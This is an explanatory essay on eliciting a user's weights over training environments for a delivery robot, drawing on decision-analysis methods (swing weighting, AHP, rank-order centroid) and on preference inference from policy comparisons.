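Savage wanted to infer beliefs from choices alone, but a developer can look up how often the streets freeze and tell the manager before asking about policies. If the manager accepts the figures, dividing each weight by its frequency gives the importance, up to a common factor. For the first manager, this gives 0.24/0.05 = 4.8 on ice and 0.56/0.70 = 0.8 on dry ground, a ratio of six. The same division also gives six for the second manager, but that is wrong because the second manager's weights were not based on a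 5% chance of ice.

### When the product is enough

Grant and Karni write that leaving belief and value mixed loses nothing essential for a single person's own decisions. Both managers want B today, and a developer can give them B without knowing why they asked for it.

That is fine unless the user is mistaken about the facts. If ice really makes up 5% of the runs, the second manager would switch to A after seeing the weather records, because this manager values every unit of return equally and A has the best average. A developer who mistakes the weight of 0.24 for a value and respects it leaves the second manager 3 points per run worse off. The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* raises the same issue for proposals in which an AI corrects people's wrong beliefs while respecting their values, since the AI would have to tell beliefs from values.

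The distinction also matters when conditions change. Suppose the firm wins customers in a colder city, where 40% of the runs are on dry ground, 20% on wet and 40% on ice, and both managers know these percentages. Their weights change because the probabilities have changed, but a unit of return on ice is as important to each of them as it was before.

| | Weight on dry | Weight on wet | Weight on ice | A | B | C |
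|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.80 | 24.0 | 47.3 | **56.0** |
| Second manager | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 52.0 | **62.0** | 58.0 |

The two managers who agreed about every policy in the old city now want different ones. If the developer reuses the old weights, both get B, and the first manager loses 8.7 points per run. The right correction multiplies each old weight by the ratio of the new frequency to the one the manager used to believe in, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The developer can't do this from the weights alone, because the correction depends on what the manager believed. A developer who assumed the second manager had believed the frequency of ice was 5% would arrive at the first manager's weights and deliver C.

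Grant and Karni give an economic example of this kind of error. A concert producer hires an agency, which can run a narrow advertising campaign or a more costly wide one. The agency thinks high, moderate and low demand are equally likely under the narrow campaign, and the wide campaign rules out low demand. The agency also envies the producer, so a gain in its own income is worth 1.5 times as much to it at moderate demand as at high demand, and 2.5 times as much at low demand. From the agency's choices, the producer infers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for high, moderate and low demand. She calculates that a fee of 16, payable unless demand is low, will get her the wide campaign and an expected profit of 134. But the agency accepts the contract and runs the narrow campaign, which leaves her with about 99. Paying for the narrow campaign from the start would have left her with 109. Her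 inferred probabilities fitted every choice she had seen, but they led her to mispredict the agency's action once that action could change which levels of demand were possible.

In a second version of the example, envy makes the agency happier when demand is low but doesn't change the value of extra money. The producer then infers the right probabilities, but her contract still fails. A manager might similarly dread icy days however well the robot performs on them. That dread is the same under every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice between A, B and C, though it would matter if the firm were deciding whether to pay for gritting the streets.

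### What is a unit of return?

Importance is measured per unit of return, and the developer chooses the unit. Suppose the developer multiplies the reward in icy runs by ten. The three policies behave as before, but their returns on ice are now 100, 400 and 550. With the managers' old weights, B scores 154.8 and C scores 177.6, so C has overtaken B. To keep the managers' preferences, the developer must divide the weight on ice by ten and rescale, which gives 0.714 on dry ground, 0.255 on wet and 0.031 on ice. A weight of 0.24 on ice can therefore be interpreted only if one knows what a point of return on ice represents.

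This can happen unintentionally. Developers often normalize returns so that the best known policy in each environment scores 1. Equal weights on those scores are equivalent to weights of about 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42 on the robot's original returns, so ice counts most only because its best return is the lowest. A user who states a weight without having seen the range of returns is unlikely to account for this.

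Rank weights are even more sensitive to how returns are defined in each environment. Adding 100 points to every icy run, say as a bonus for finishing, raises each policy's score by the same amount under fixed weights and changes no comparison. Under User-Oriented Robustness, the same bonus would make ice policy A's best ground instead of its worst, so ice would get the least weight per run instead of the most. Both kinds of weights require the user to compare gains in different environments, but rank weights also require a return of 40 to be as bad on ice as on dry ground.

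### How often to train on ice

The share of training runs that the developer draws from each environment is a third number, easily confused with these two. The developer might draw ice in half the runs because the robot learns slowly there, though ice makes up 5% of real use and has a weight of 0.24. Conversely, if the robot still falls immediately on any ice, the developer might leave ice out for a while because the robot learns nothing from those runs. Wen and colleagues choose environments by predicted difficulty, which likewise depends on the current policy and not on the user.

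Under domain randomization, each environment's share of the training runs acts as its weight. A developer can correct for this by multiplying each run's contribution to the update by the user's weight for that environment divided by its training share. With shares of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 for dry, wet and icy ground, the multipliers are 1.87, 1 and 0.48. The robot then practises on ice half the time but still trains for the user's weights.

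Developers of language models now make the same decision when they train one model by reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, such as mathematics and programming. Each kind of task acts as an environment, although the model can tell from the prompt which kind it has. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) chooses tasks by training a model on each candidate, testing it on a set of hard reasoning problems, and ranking the candidates by the results. One version takes the tasks with the best average score across all the kinds of problem in the test, so the weights in that average help decide what the model trains on. The other takes the best few tasks for each kind of problem and pools them. Neither version selects a task because it is common in use, and either can leave out a task that users care about because another one teaches the same skill better.

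The shares can also reflect convenience. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) roughly follows the proportions in an existing technical report, repeating the small datasets and sampling from the large ones. Each kind of task has its own reward function, so the problem of units returns, because a point for a correct proof need not be worth the same as a point for a working program.

Research on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, separates the quantities more cleanly, though it doesn't use reinforcement learning. *Olmix* (2026) looks for the mix of training text that gives the lowest average error over a list of test tasks. The weights in that average are equal and fixed beforehand. *LinMix* (2026) also distinguishes the mix from the natural proportions of the text, and describes methods that flatten those proportions before trying out mixes so that the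 largest sources don't crowd out the rest. However, natural proportions measure how much text exists, not how often users will need it. Weighting the test tasks equally is also a judgment of importance that somebody has to make, even if only by choosing which tasks to include.

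## Can the developer simply ask for numbers?

Decision analysis is the field that helps people choose between options with several good and bad points, and its practitioners have been asking people for weights since the 1970s. A flat has a rent, a distance from work and a distance from the shops, which the field calls its attributes. The usual score for an option $a$ is

$$v(a)=\sum_j w_j\,v_j(a)$$

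where $v_j(a)$ runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute $j$ to 1 at the best, and the weights sum to 1. If each environment counts as an attribute and the return there as its level, this is the fixed-weight score on a different scale. A developer can therefore put the field's questions to the manager of the delivery firm, with kinds of ground in place of rent and distance. But the experiments on how well people answer such questions were about attributes of options, such as flats and means of transport. None of them was about environments, so their results carry over only by analogy.

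### Importance and swings

The quickest procedure is direct rating, in which the developer asks the manager, "From 0 to 100, how important is icy ground?" In point allocation, the manager divides 100 points among the three kinds of ground. In the simple multi-attribute rating technique (SMART), the manager gives 10 points to the least important ground and scores the others relative to it.

People answer such questions readily, but it's hard to know what their answers mean. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker who says that salary matters most but wouldn't take a worse job for ten marks more in pay. Similarly, a developer who hears that "ice is very important" doesn't learn how much return on dry ground the manager would give up for ten more points on ice.

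Swing weighting makes the comparison explicit. The developer might say: "Imagine a robot whose return on each type of ground is the lowest that any of our three policies achieves there: 60 on dry ground, 60 on wet and 10 on ice. Out of a thousand runs, 700 are on dry ground, 250 on wet and 50 on ice. If you could raise only one of these returns to the highest that any of the policies achieves, which would you choose?" Suppose the manager picks ice, where the return would rise from 10 to 55. That swing gets 100 points, and the manager then scores the other two swings against it, giving 60 to dry ground and 10 to wet.

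| | Dry | Wet | Icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best return | 60 to 90 | 60 to 70 | 10 to 55 |
| Range | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Manager's score for the swing | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Score divided by range | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.22 |
| Fixed weight | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Score misread as a weight per unit | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

The 60 points for dry ground cover a range of 30 units of return, so each unit is worth 2 points. Dividing each ground's points by its range and rescaling gives fixed weights of 0.38, 0.19 and 0.43. With these weights, policy A scores 50.2, B 61.1 and C 57.9, so the manager should get B. A developer who forgets to divide, and uses the points themselves as weights per unit of return, puts too much weight on the ground where the policies differ most. The policies then score 41.2, 55.9 and 57.1, and the developer delivers C.

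The developer can also use the weights to check the manager's answers. Dividing each weight by the ground's frequency, as in the previous section, shows that a point of return in an icy run matters about 16 times as much to this manager as a point in a dry one. If the manager finds this ratio absurd when told of it, the developer should revisit the scores.

Swing weighting assumes that the manager has fixed weights. Suppose the manager instead weights environments by rank, with a robustness degree of 1, so that B is the right policy. On the imaginary robot, raising the return on wet ground from 60 to 70 would make wet ground the robot's best ground, and this manager gives little weight to return there. The manager's honest scores would be about 100 for dry ground, 30 for ice and 4 for wet, and the fixed weights calculated from them would lead the developer to choose A instead of B.

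### Comparing two grounds at a time

In a trade-off question, the manager supplies a return instead of a score. The developer describes a robot that returns 90 on dry ground, 60 on wet and 10 on ice, and another that returns 60 on dry and 60 on wet, then asks how much the second would have to return on ice to be exactly as good as the first. If the manager's answers are consistent with the swing scores, this one will be 37. Gaining 30 units on dry ground is then as good as gaining 27 on ice, so the weight on ice is 30/27, or 1.11, times the weight on dry ground. The answer to a similar question about wet ground should be 14.5, and since the weights sum to 1, the two answers determine all three weights. The developer doesn't have to divide by any range, because the answers are already in units of return. But the manager has to imagine robots that nobody has built and find the exact return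 that would make them equally good.

In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the manager compares every pair of grounds and says how much more important one is than the other, either as a whole number from 1 to 9 or in words that stand for those numbers, such as "strongly more important" for 5. These ratios are seldom perfectly consistent, so a calculation finds a set of weights that fits them. The scale is too coarse for this manager, whose swing scores make ice 1.67 times as important as dry ground and 10 times as important as wet ground. The nearest numbers on the scale are 2 and 9.

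A further problem is that the same words can stand for different numbers. In one experiment, Pöyhönen and her colleagues gave some participants the ordinary scale and others a "balanced" one on which "strongly more important" meant 2.33. Participants chose that phrase at similar rates, in 22% of comparisons on the ordinary scale and 18% on the balanced one. But if a manager used it to compare two kinds of ground, the more important one would get a weight of 0.83 on the ordinary scale and 0.70 on the balanced one, so the same answer could lead to a robot that behaves differently.

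The best-worst method requires fewer comparisons. The manager names the most important ground, $B$, and the least important, $W$, then compares $B$ with each of the others and each of the others with $W$. If $b_{Bj}$ and $b_{jW}$ are the stated ratios, the method chooses the weights that make the largest discrepancy $\xi$ as small as possible:

$$\left|\,b_{Bj}-\frac{w_B}{w_j}\right|\le\xi,\qquad \left|\,b_{jW}-\frac{w_j}{w_W}\right|\le\xi$$

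A large $\xi$ means that the answers contradict each other. For ten environments, the best-worst method tak 17 comparisons, while comparing every pair in AHP takes 45 and trade-offs against a single environment take 9. Questions in both AHP and the best-worst method can mention the range of returns, though the usual AHP question doesn't.

### People underreact to the range

If a swing gets smaller, its score should too. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested this in two experiments with direct ratings, swing weights and trade-offs. The direct ratings did not change with the range. Swing weights and trade-offs did, but less than the theory requires. Trade-offs also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two procedures.

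Adding or removing a policy can therefore distort the weights. Suppose the firm rules out A because it falls too often on ice. Among B and C, the return on ice ranges only from 40 to 55, and on dry ground from 60 to 80. A manager whose opinions haven't changed should now give dry ground 100 points, ice about 83 and wet ground 25. A manager who remembers that ice matters most may instead repeat the old scores of 60, 10 and 100. Even if the developer divides by the new ranges correctly, the weight on ice comes out at 0.63, and C beats B by 56.9 to 54.1, although B was ahead of C before A was removed.

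The obvious correction is to state the range in the question. Fischer's results suggest that this helps, since the two procedures that state the range were the two that responded to it. But mentioning the range in passing may not be enough. Pöyhönen describes an experiment in which some AHP questions stated the range and others didn't. The answers showed no clear difference, which she attributes partly to the experiment's design. A more demanding check would be to ask for swing scores twice, with different ranges, and see whether the weights per unit of return agree.

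### Splitting rain into three

The developer also decides how finely to divide the environments. Suppose they split "wet" into drizzle, steady rain and downpour, and each policy does equally well in all three. The total weight on wet ground should stay the same, but people often give a category more total weight when it is split. Decision analysts call this the splitting bias.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start by dividing the weight equally among whatever is on the list, then adjust toward their real preferences and stop too soon. In a simple version of this idea, the reported weight on a category that takes up $m$ of the $n$ entries is

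$$w'=(1-a)\,w+a\,\frac{m}{n}$$

where $w$ is the real weight and $a$ is the strength of the pull. Take the manager's real weight of 0.19 on wet ground, and suppose the adjustment stops halfway, so $a=0.5$. With three entries on the list, the manager reports 0.26 for wet ground. With five entries, the three kinds of rain together get 0.40.

Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system. Each employee weighted the attributes once in a flat list and once in a hierarchy, where they first weighted broad groups and then divided each group's weight among its members. The results supported the idea that people adjust too little, and the model could then estimate what the weights would have been with full adjustment. The correction needs both sets of weights. In the simple version,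 the manager's two answers differ by $a(3/5-1/3)$, so the developer can solve for $a$, which is 0.5, and then recover the real weight of 0.19. The accuracy of the correction depends on the assumption about where people start.

Pöyhönen found a less regular pattern. In her experiment with Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, splitting an attribute raised some individuals' weights and lowered others. She argues that earlier experimenters had drawn conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups, and that such averages may not match anyone's opinion. A single correction for everyone could therefore make some people's weights worse, which is a reason to follow Jacobi and Hobbs in collecting both sets of weights from the same person.

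Splitting may be a greater problem with environments than with attributes. Rent and distance are separate attributes, but friction varies continuously from dry asphalt to black ice, and the developer could divide it into three blocks or thirty. If most of the blocks are slippery, a manager who starts from equal weights gives most of the weight to slippery surfaces.

### The pull toward equal weights

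The same tendency can appear without any splitting. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) asked 146 university students to weight the attributes of different kinds of public transport. They compared AHP, the best-worst method, point allocation, SMART and swing weighting, each with a flat list of attributes and with a hierarchy. Weights from AHP and the best-worst method were less equal than those from the other three. The hierarchy made the weights less equal in all five methods, though by different amounts.

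In the robot example, a pull toward equal weights would often do no harm, because equal weights lead to B anyway. But it would harm a manager whose real weights are 0.60 on ice, 0.29 on dry ground and 0.11 on wet ground. That manager should get C, but weights halfway between the real ones and equal weights lead to B.

These results favor asking about pairs of environments and grouping the environments first. But less equal weights aren't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows how much the students really cared about each attribute. AHP's scale may push weights apart. With two attributes, the smallest step away from "equally important" raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.67. Grouping may also just change the starting point. If the developer first asks about frozen and unfrozen ground, a manager who starts from equal weights would begin with half the weight on ice instead of a third.

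An experiment with a known right answer is more convincing, and Rezaei ran one on SMART and swing weighting. People estimated quantities whose true weights the experimenter knew. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports that both procedures gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. This supports a real pull toward equal weights, at least when people are estimating facts. A manager's preferences can't be checked in the same way, because their true weights aren't known.

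### The numbers the developer mentions

SMART starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points, while swing weighting starts by giving the most important one 100. This should make no difference, since only the ratios between the scores count. *On the Convergence of Multiattribute Weighting Methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 2001) compared SMART, swing weighting, AHP, direct rating and trade-offs in an online experiment. Each participant made up a decision problem and weighted its attributes with all five procedures, and the procedures gave different weights.

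Pöyhönen attributes this to people moving away from the starting number in roughly even steps. For four attributes, someone might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top attribute's weight is 0.50 with the SMART scores and 0.29 with the swing scores. She concludes that the numbers mostly convey the order of the attributes, whereas in theory they are ratios. If she is right, a developer should trust the manager's order of the swings (ice, then dry, then wet) more than the claim that ice is worth exactly 10 times as much as wet.

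A similar problem affects trade-offs, even though the manager names a return instead of a score. In the question about dry ground and ice, the manager raises the return on ice from 10. Stopping too early, say at 30 instead of 37, lowers the weight on dry ground from 0.38 to 0.31 and raises the other two. The developer could instead compare against wet ground, the least important, and ask, "How far would the return on dry ground have to rise from 60 to be worth as much as raising wet ground from 60 to 70?" The consistent answer is 65. If the manager stops at 63, the weight on dry ground rises from 0.38 to 0.51, so stopping too early now causes the opposite error.

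Sun and colleagues tested this with 336 people from six European countries. Each participant chose a flat by its rent, its distance from work and its distance from the shops, and answered both versions of the trade-off question. When the most important attribute was the reference, the mean weights were 0.592 for the most important attribute, 0.272 for the middle and 0.135 for the least important. When the least important attribute was the reference, they were 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116. The differences are in the predicted direction and unlikely to be due to chance. They look small on average, but one participant's weights for the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two versions.

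To see whether this would affect decisions, the researchers used each participant's weights to rank five made-up flats, none of which was better than another in every respect. They repeated this with 100 sets of flats. The average correlation between the rankings from the two versions was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from careless or inconsistent answers, since people would not give exactly the same trade-offs twice even without an anchor.

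To correct the bias, Sun and colleagues tested the best-worst trade-off, which fits one set of weights to both versions, as the best-worst method does. It gave mean weights of 0.581 for the most important attribute and 0.299 for the middle one, between those from the two versions. They take this as evidence that the procedure reduces the bias. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a compromise between two sets of answers will usually lie between them, whether or not it is closer to what the person wants. Also, with three attributes, the procedure always gives the least important one the same weight as the second version does. Still, asking in both directions shows the developer how much the manager's answers depend on the direction of the question, and for three kinds of ground it takes only one more question.

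The starting number can also bias a question about the returns themselves. The fixed-weight score assumes that a rise on ice from 10 to 20 is worth as much as a rise from 45 to 55. To check this, the developer can ask the user which return divides the whole range into two equally valuable improvements. An answer of 32.5 fits the assumption, while an answer of 20 would mean that the first few points matter most. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) reports an experiment with 320 people in which the midpoint participants named depended on the one the questioner had suggested first. Adding a suggestion from the opposite direction reduced the effect, and so did not suggesting any number.

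It is unclear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) note in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting* that nobody had reported such biases in real applications, and they suspect that nobody had looked. A manager who will have to live with the robot's behavior may think harder than a student answering a questionnaire, and an experienced analyst can point out contradictions as they arise. In Pöyhönen's trial, teaching people the method before asking for weights reduced the biases, but she calls the result very preliminary because the groups were small.

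### Asking only for the order

If the manager's numbers convey little beyond an order, the developer could ask for the order alone and let a formula supply the weights. The manager of the delivery firm ranks the swings as ice first, dry ground second and wet ground third. Many sets of swing weights fit that ranking. At the extremes, ice has all the weight, or ice and dry ground share it equally, or all three have a third each. The average of these three extremes is 0.61 for ice, 0.28 for dry ground and 0.11 for wet. These are the rank-order centroid weights, and for $n$ environments the weight on the one ranked $i$-th is

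$$w_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{1}{j}$$

These numbers still apply to swings, so the developer has to divide them by the ranges, which gives 0.40 on ice, 0.27 on dry ground and 0.33 on wet. B wins again. If the developer forgot to divide, they would again choose C.

Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, tested the formula by computer simulation. They generated random options and random "true" weights, then gave several formulas only the order of the weights. They counted how often each formula picked the best option and measured how much value was lost when it didn't. All the formulas did surprisingly well, and the centroid was the most accurate.

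Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, ran similar simulations with 5 to 15 attributes and 5 to 50 options, using 5,000 random problems for each combination. Choosing with centroid weights gave the best option in 81% of cases on average, and one of the best two in at least 90%. The success rate fell moderately with more options and rose slightly with more attributes.

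A developer will probably get slightly worse results with policies. Many random options are worse than some other option under every set of weights that keeps the given order, and Sarabando and Dias think this helps to explain the centroid's success. A developer would normally discard such policies before asking the manager anything, which leaves a harder choice. If every set of swing weights in the manager's order is equally likely, B has a 71% chance of being the best policy and C has a 29% chance.

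The simulations also favor the centroid, because they draw the true weights evenly from all those that fit the order, and the centroid is the average of those weights. Real people's weights may cluster elsewhere. Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that people had given analysts for real decisions. The centroid did relatively poorly. One of the formulas that came closest to people's weights makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it, which for three environments gives 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. These are much more equal than the centroid's 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. But the comparison can't show which formula is closest to what people want, because the weights they gave may have been too equal. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights*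 raises a more basic objection, that the "real" weights are unknown and may not exist.

Ranking doesn't avoid the splitting problem either. Pöyhönen points out that rank-based weights change when an attribute is divided, even if the person ranks everything with perfect consistency. Two examples show this without changing any of the manager's answers. Splitting wet ground into drizzle, steady rain and downpour, all ranked below dry ground, raises its combined centroid weight from 0.11 to 0.29. If wet ground stays whole and ice is split evenly into snow and black ice, dry ground outranks each half by the manager's original scores, and the total weight for ice drops from 0.61 to 0.42.

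How much the manager's numbers add to the ranking depends on how noisy they are. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error (1998)* describes a simulation in which people's answers contain random errors. Weights based on ratios led to better decisions than rank-based weights when the errors were small or moderate, and to equally good ones when the errors were large. Both did much better than equal weights. But the simulated errors had no consistent direction, unlike the biases in the experiments above, so the simulation probably overstates how well ratio-based weights would do in practice.

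The developer could therefore ask for the order first and use the scores only to check whether they favor the same policy. In the robot example, the order rules out A, because A is not the best policy under any swing weights that rank ice first and dry ground second. The manager then has to choose between B and C, and may find it easier to choose directly than to express the preference as a set of weights.

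## How can weights be inferred from choices between policies?

A manager who chooses policy B over policy C reveals something about the weights without naming a number. A comparison query asks which of two policies is better. Methods from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where one policy pursues several goals such as speed and low energy use, can infer the weights from the answers. Much of the mathematics applies directly here, because a developer can treat each environment as an objective. No experiment in this section did so, however, so the findings about how people behaved apply to the delivery robot only by analogy.

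### One objective for each kind of ground

Give the reward three components, one each for dry, wet and icy ground. The simulator draws the ground when a run begins. During the run it pays the reward only into that ground's component, divided by the ground's frequency, and leaves the other two at zero. Averaged over many runs, component $i$ comes to

$$P(p_i)\times\frac{J(\pi,p_i)}{P(p_i)}=J(\pi,p_i)$$

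Policy B's components are 80, 70 and 40, which is its return profile. The weights on the objectives are then the fixed weights. Without the division, the components would be 56, 17.5 and 2. These would already include the frequencies, so the weights on them would measure the importance of a unit of return.

In much research on learning from comparisons, people compare two runs instead of two policies. Suppose the manager watches two runs on ice, with returns of 15 and 45, and prefers the second. Under fixed weights, the second run's advantage is 30 times the weight on ice, so it comes out ahead whether that weight is 0.01 or 0.90. A developer can learn from such answers what makes a good run, but not how much weight the manager gives ice relative to dry ground.

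The manager has to compare whole return profiles, in which a gain on one ground comes with a loss on another. Comparing a run on ice with one on dry ground doesn't solve the problem, because whether 40 on ice beats 60 on dry ground depends on where the developer put the zero of each scale. Those zeros don't affect choices between policies under fixed weights.

### What two choices reveal

Switching from A to B loses 10 points on dry ground and gains 10 on wet ground and 30 on ice. A manager who prefers B must have weights with $10w_{\text{wet}}+30w_{\text{icy}}>10w_{\text{dry}}$. Since the weights sum to 1, this becomes

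$$w_{\text{wet}}+2w_{\text{icy}}>0.5$$

Switching from C to B gains 20 on dry ground and 10 on wet, and loses 15 on ice. Preferring B to C therefore means

$$2w_{\text{wet}}+7w_{\text{icy}}<4$$

Both conditions hold for 62% of all possible sets of weights. The weight on ice could still be anything from 0 to 0.57, and the weight on wet ground anything from 0 to 1. The developer knows that B is the best of the three but very little else about the weights.

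That is enough for choosing among A, B and C. The weights themselves matter when the developer has hundreds of candidates or wants to train a new policy for this manager. The developer would then have to ask further questions using new profiles. For example, if the manager preferred a fourth policy with returns of 85, 50 and 50 to B, the weight on wet ground would have to be below 0.30.

### Allowing for inconsistent answers

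People sometimes give different answers to the same question, especially when the options are close. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing B over A depends on how far B is ahead by the user's weights:

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left[V_w(B)-V_w(A)\right]}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the policy that scores higher under their weights. For the manager in the earlier example, whose weights are 0.56 on dry ground, 0.20 on wet and 0.24 on ice, B scores 3.6 points higher than A. This manager picks B 86% of the time if $\beta=0.5$, but only 59% of the time if $\beta=0.1$. The developer looks for the weights that make the user's actual answers most probable.

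With few answers, this procedure puts all the weight on one environment. After the first answer, that B beats A, the best-fitting weights are all on ice, because B's lead is greatest there. A developer who trusted them would deliver C. After the second answer, that B beats C, the best fit puts all the weight on wet ground. Averaging over all the weights consistent with the answers is safer. If the manager makes no mistakes, the average after both answers is 0.33 on dry ground, 0.42 on wet ground and 0.25 on ice.

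An experiment with a household robot may show the same problem. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained one policy that takes the weights on five objectives, such as safety and speed, as an input. They then inferred the weights for several scenarios from people's answers and compared them with weights designed by experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions. With 20 or 50 comparisons between pairs of runs, the similarity was only 0.36. Equal weights would have scored higher, with no need to ask anyone, since their similarity to any non-negative weights on five objectives is at least 0.45. The inferred weights were also more concentrated on a few objectives than those from any other kind of human input. With 500 comparisons, the similarity rose to 0.90.

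The inferred weights also depend on $\beta$. Suppose the manager picks B over A in eight of ten similar questions. Under the model, $\beta$ times B's lead must then be about 1.39, so B leads by 2.8 points if $\beta$ is 0.5 and by 5.5 points if it is 0.25. These leads imply different weights, so a developer who guesses $\beta$ is partly guessing the weights too. Comparisons with a fourth policy could determine both $\beta$ and the weights, provided that the manager is equally reliable for every pair.

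### Measuring against a parked robot

A choice between policies A and B shows which one the user prefers, but not by how much. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a "do nothing" policy, which scores zero on every objective. For the delivery firm, this is a robot that stays parked. (If a parked robot's return isn't zero, the developer can subtract it from the other policies' returns on the same ground.) A robot that runs B on a random 90% of jobs and stays parked for the rest is worth exactly 0.9 times as much as one that always runs B. The developer varies the percentage until the manager has no preference between this mixture and A. That percentage is A's worth as a fraction of B's.

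The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Find the best policy for each objective alone, and ask the user to compare these until one emerges as the favorite. This is the benchmark.
2. Add policies whose profiles differ as much as possible from combinations of those already chosen, until no policy adds a new direction. Together these are the basis policies.
3. For each of the other basis policies, find the ratio of its value to the benchmark's, by comparing mixtures with "do nothing".
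4. Solve the resulting linear equations for the weights.
5. Find the best policy for those weights.

To see this at work, let A, B and C be the basis policies, since they are the best of the three on dry, wet and icy ground respectively. Suppose the manager has the weights above and reports no difference when two options are within one point of each other. Two comparisons make B the benchmark. The developer then asks whether A is better than a robot that runs B half the time. It is, so the next question raises B's share to 75%, then to 87.5%, then to 93.75%. There the manager sees no difference. For C, six questions lead to a share of 85.9%. The equations are

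$$V_w(A)=0.9375\,V_w(B),\qquad V_w(C)=0.859\,V_w(B),\qquad w_{\text{dry}}+w_{\text{wet}}+w_{\text{icy}}=1$$

and their solution is 0.50 on dry ground, 0.29 on wet and 0.21 on ice. The true weights are 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24.

An error of 0.01 in A's ratio has become an error of 0.09 in the weight on wet ground. The three profiles are fairly similar, so small errors in the ratios can cause large errors in the weights. Step 2 is meant to reduce this effect. A robot that returned 90 on dry ground and fell over at once on anything else would be useful for measurement, even though it would be useless to the firm, because its value depends only on the weight on dry ground.

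The first two of the example's 12 questions were enough to show that B was the best of the three policies. The other ten are useful only if the developer then trains a policy that fits the weights better than B. They also require the manager to imagine a robot that stays in the depot on one job in sixteen, chosen at random.

With $k$ objectives, Shao and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows in proportion to $k\log(k/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference in value that the user notices. Going from three environments to thirty would multiply the questions by somewhat more than ten. The guarantee on the final policy is weaker because its bound on the lost value shrinks only with the cube root of $\varepsilon$. Halving the bound therefore requires a user who notices differences eight times smaller, which a developer can't arrange. The bound also grows exponentially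 with the number of independent objectives, unless the developer first estimates $\varepsilon$ and uses it to ignore directions in which policies barely differ. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the cube root can be improved.

Shao and colleagues point out that the comparison part works for any set of options with a linear score. Their example is coffee beans described by qualities such as body and aroma, where mixing with "do nothing" means diluting the coffee. Return profiles are also such a set, so the count of questions applies to environments. Finding the best policy for given weights is harder for the robot, though. Shao and colleagues assume a known system whose state the policy can see, but the robot can't see which ground it is on. Also, a developer who trains a neural network gets only an approximately best policy.

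Another practical weakness is that the procedure assumes every answer is correct. If the manager wrongly prefers the 75% mixture to A, the search for A's ratio never goes above 75% again, and every later question about A is wasted. The work is theoretical and includes no test on people.

### How should a policy be shown to the user?

The manager would learn nothing about how safe the robot is from reading a policy's rule for choosing actions. Watching one run of each policy isn't much better because, as Shao and colleagues explain, it isn't enough to compare a policy that randomly produces good or bad runs with one that is consistently mediocre. Even a larger random sample can miss the cases that matter most. If the manager watches 20 runs of policy A, there is a 36% chance that none of them is on ice.

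Shao and colleagues instead propose a small set of weighted runs whose weighted average return equals the policy's value on every objective. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that $k+1$ runs are enough. Their algorithm builds the set by extending a few partial runs one step at a time. After each step, it drops the surplus runs and adjusts the weights of the others so the average stays exact.

Suppose policy A returns 0 in four out of five icy runs because it falls, and 50 in the fifth. A manager can then quickly understand one valid set of weighted runs: a dry run returning 90 with weight 0.70, a wet run returning 60 with weight 0.25, an icy fall with weight 0.04, and an icy success with weight 0.01.

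But matching the averages doesn't guarantee that the runs represent the policy accurately. A dry run returning 84 with weight 0.75, a wet run returning 62.5 with weight 0.24 and an icy success with weight 0.01 have the same averages, if A produces such runs. The manager would then see ice in 1% of runs and no falls. The idealized user in the proof cares only about the averages, so this wouldn't affect them, but it could mislead a real user. The developer can prevent this by building a separate set for each kind of ground. Each set needs at most two runs, so the whole policy needs at most six, and the developer can show the frequencies beside them.

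In a similar test with people, Hwang and colleagues showed participants two groups of runs, each produced with one set of weights, and asked which group was better. The similarity to the experts' weights was 0.94 with 25 comparisons between groups of two and 0.86 with ten comparisons between groups of five, but only 0.36 with fifty comparisons of single runs. All three versions show 100 runs in total, so with grouping participants gave fewer answers but watched just as many runs. Some of the improvement may come from the method of fitting the weights, which also differed, because each group comparison ruled out part of the range of possible weights instead of being fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula.

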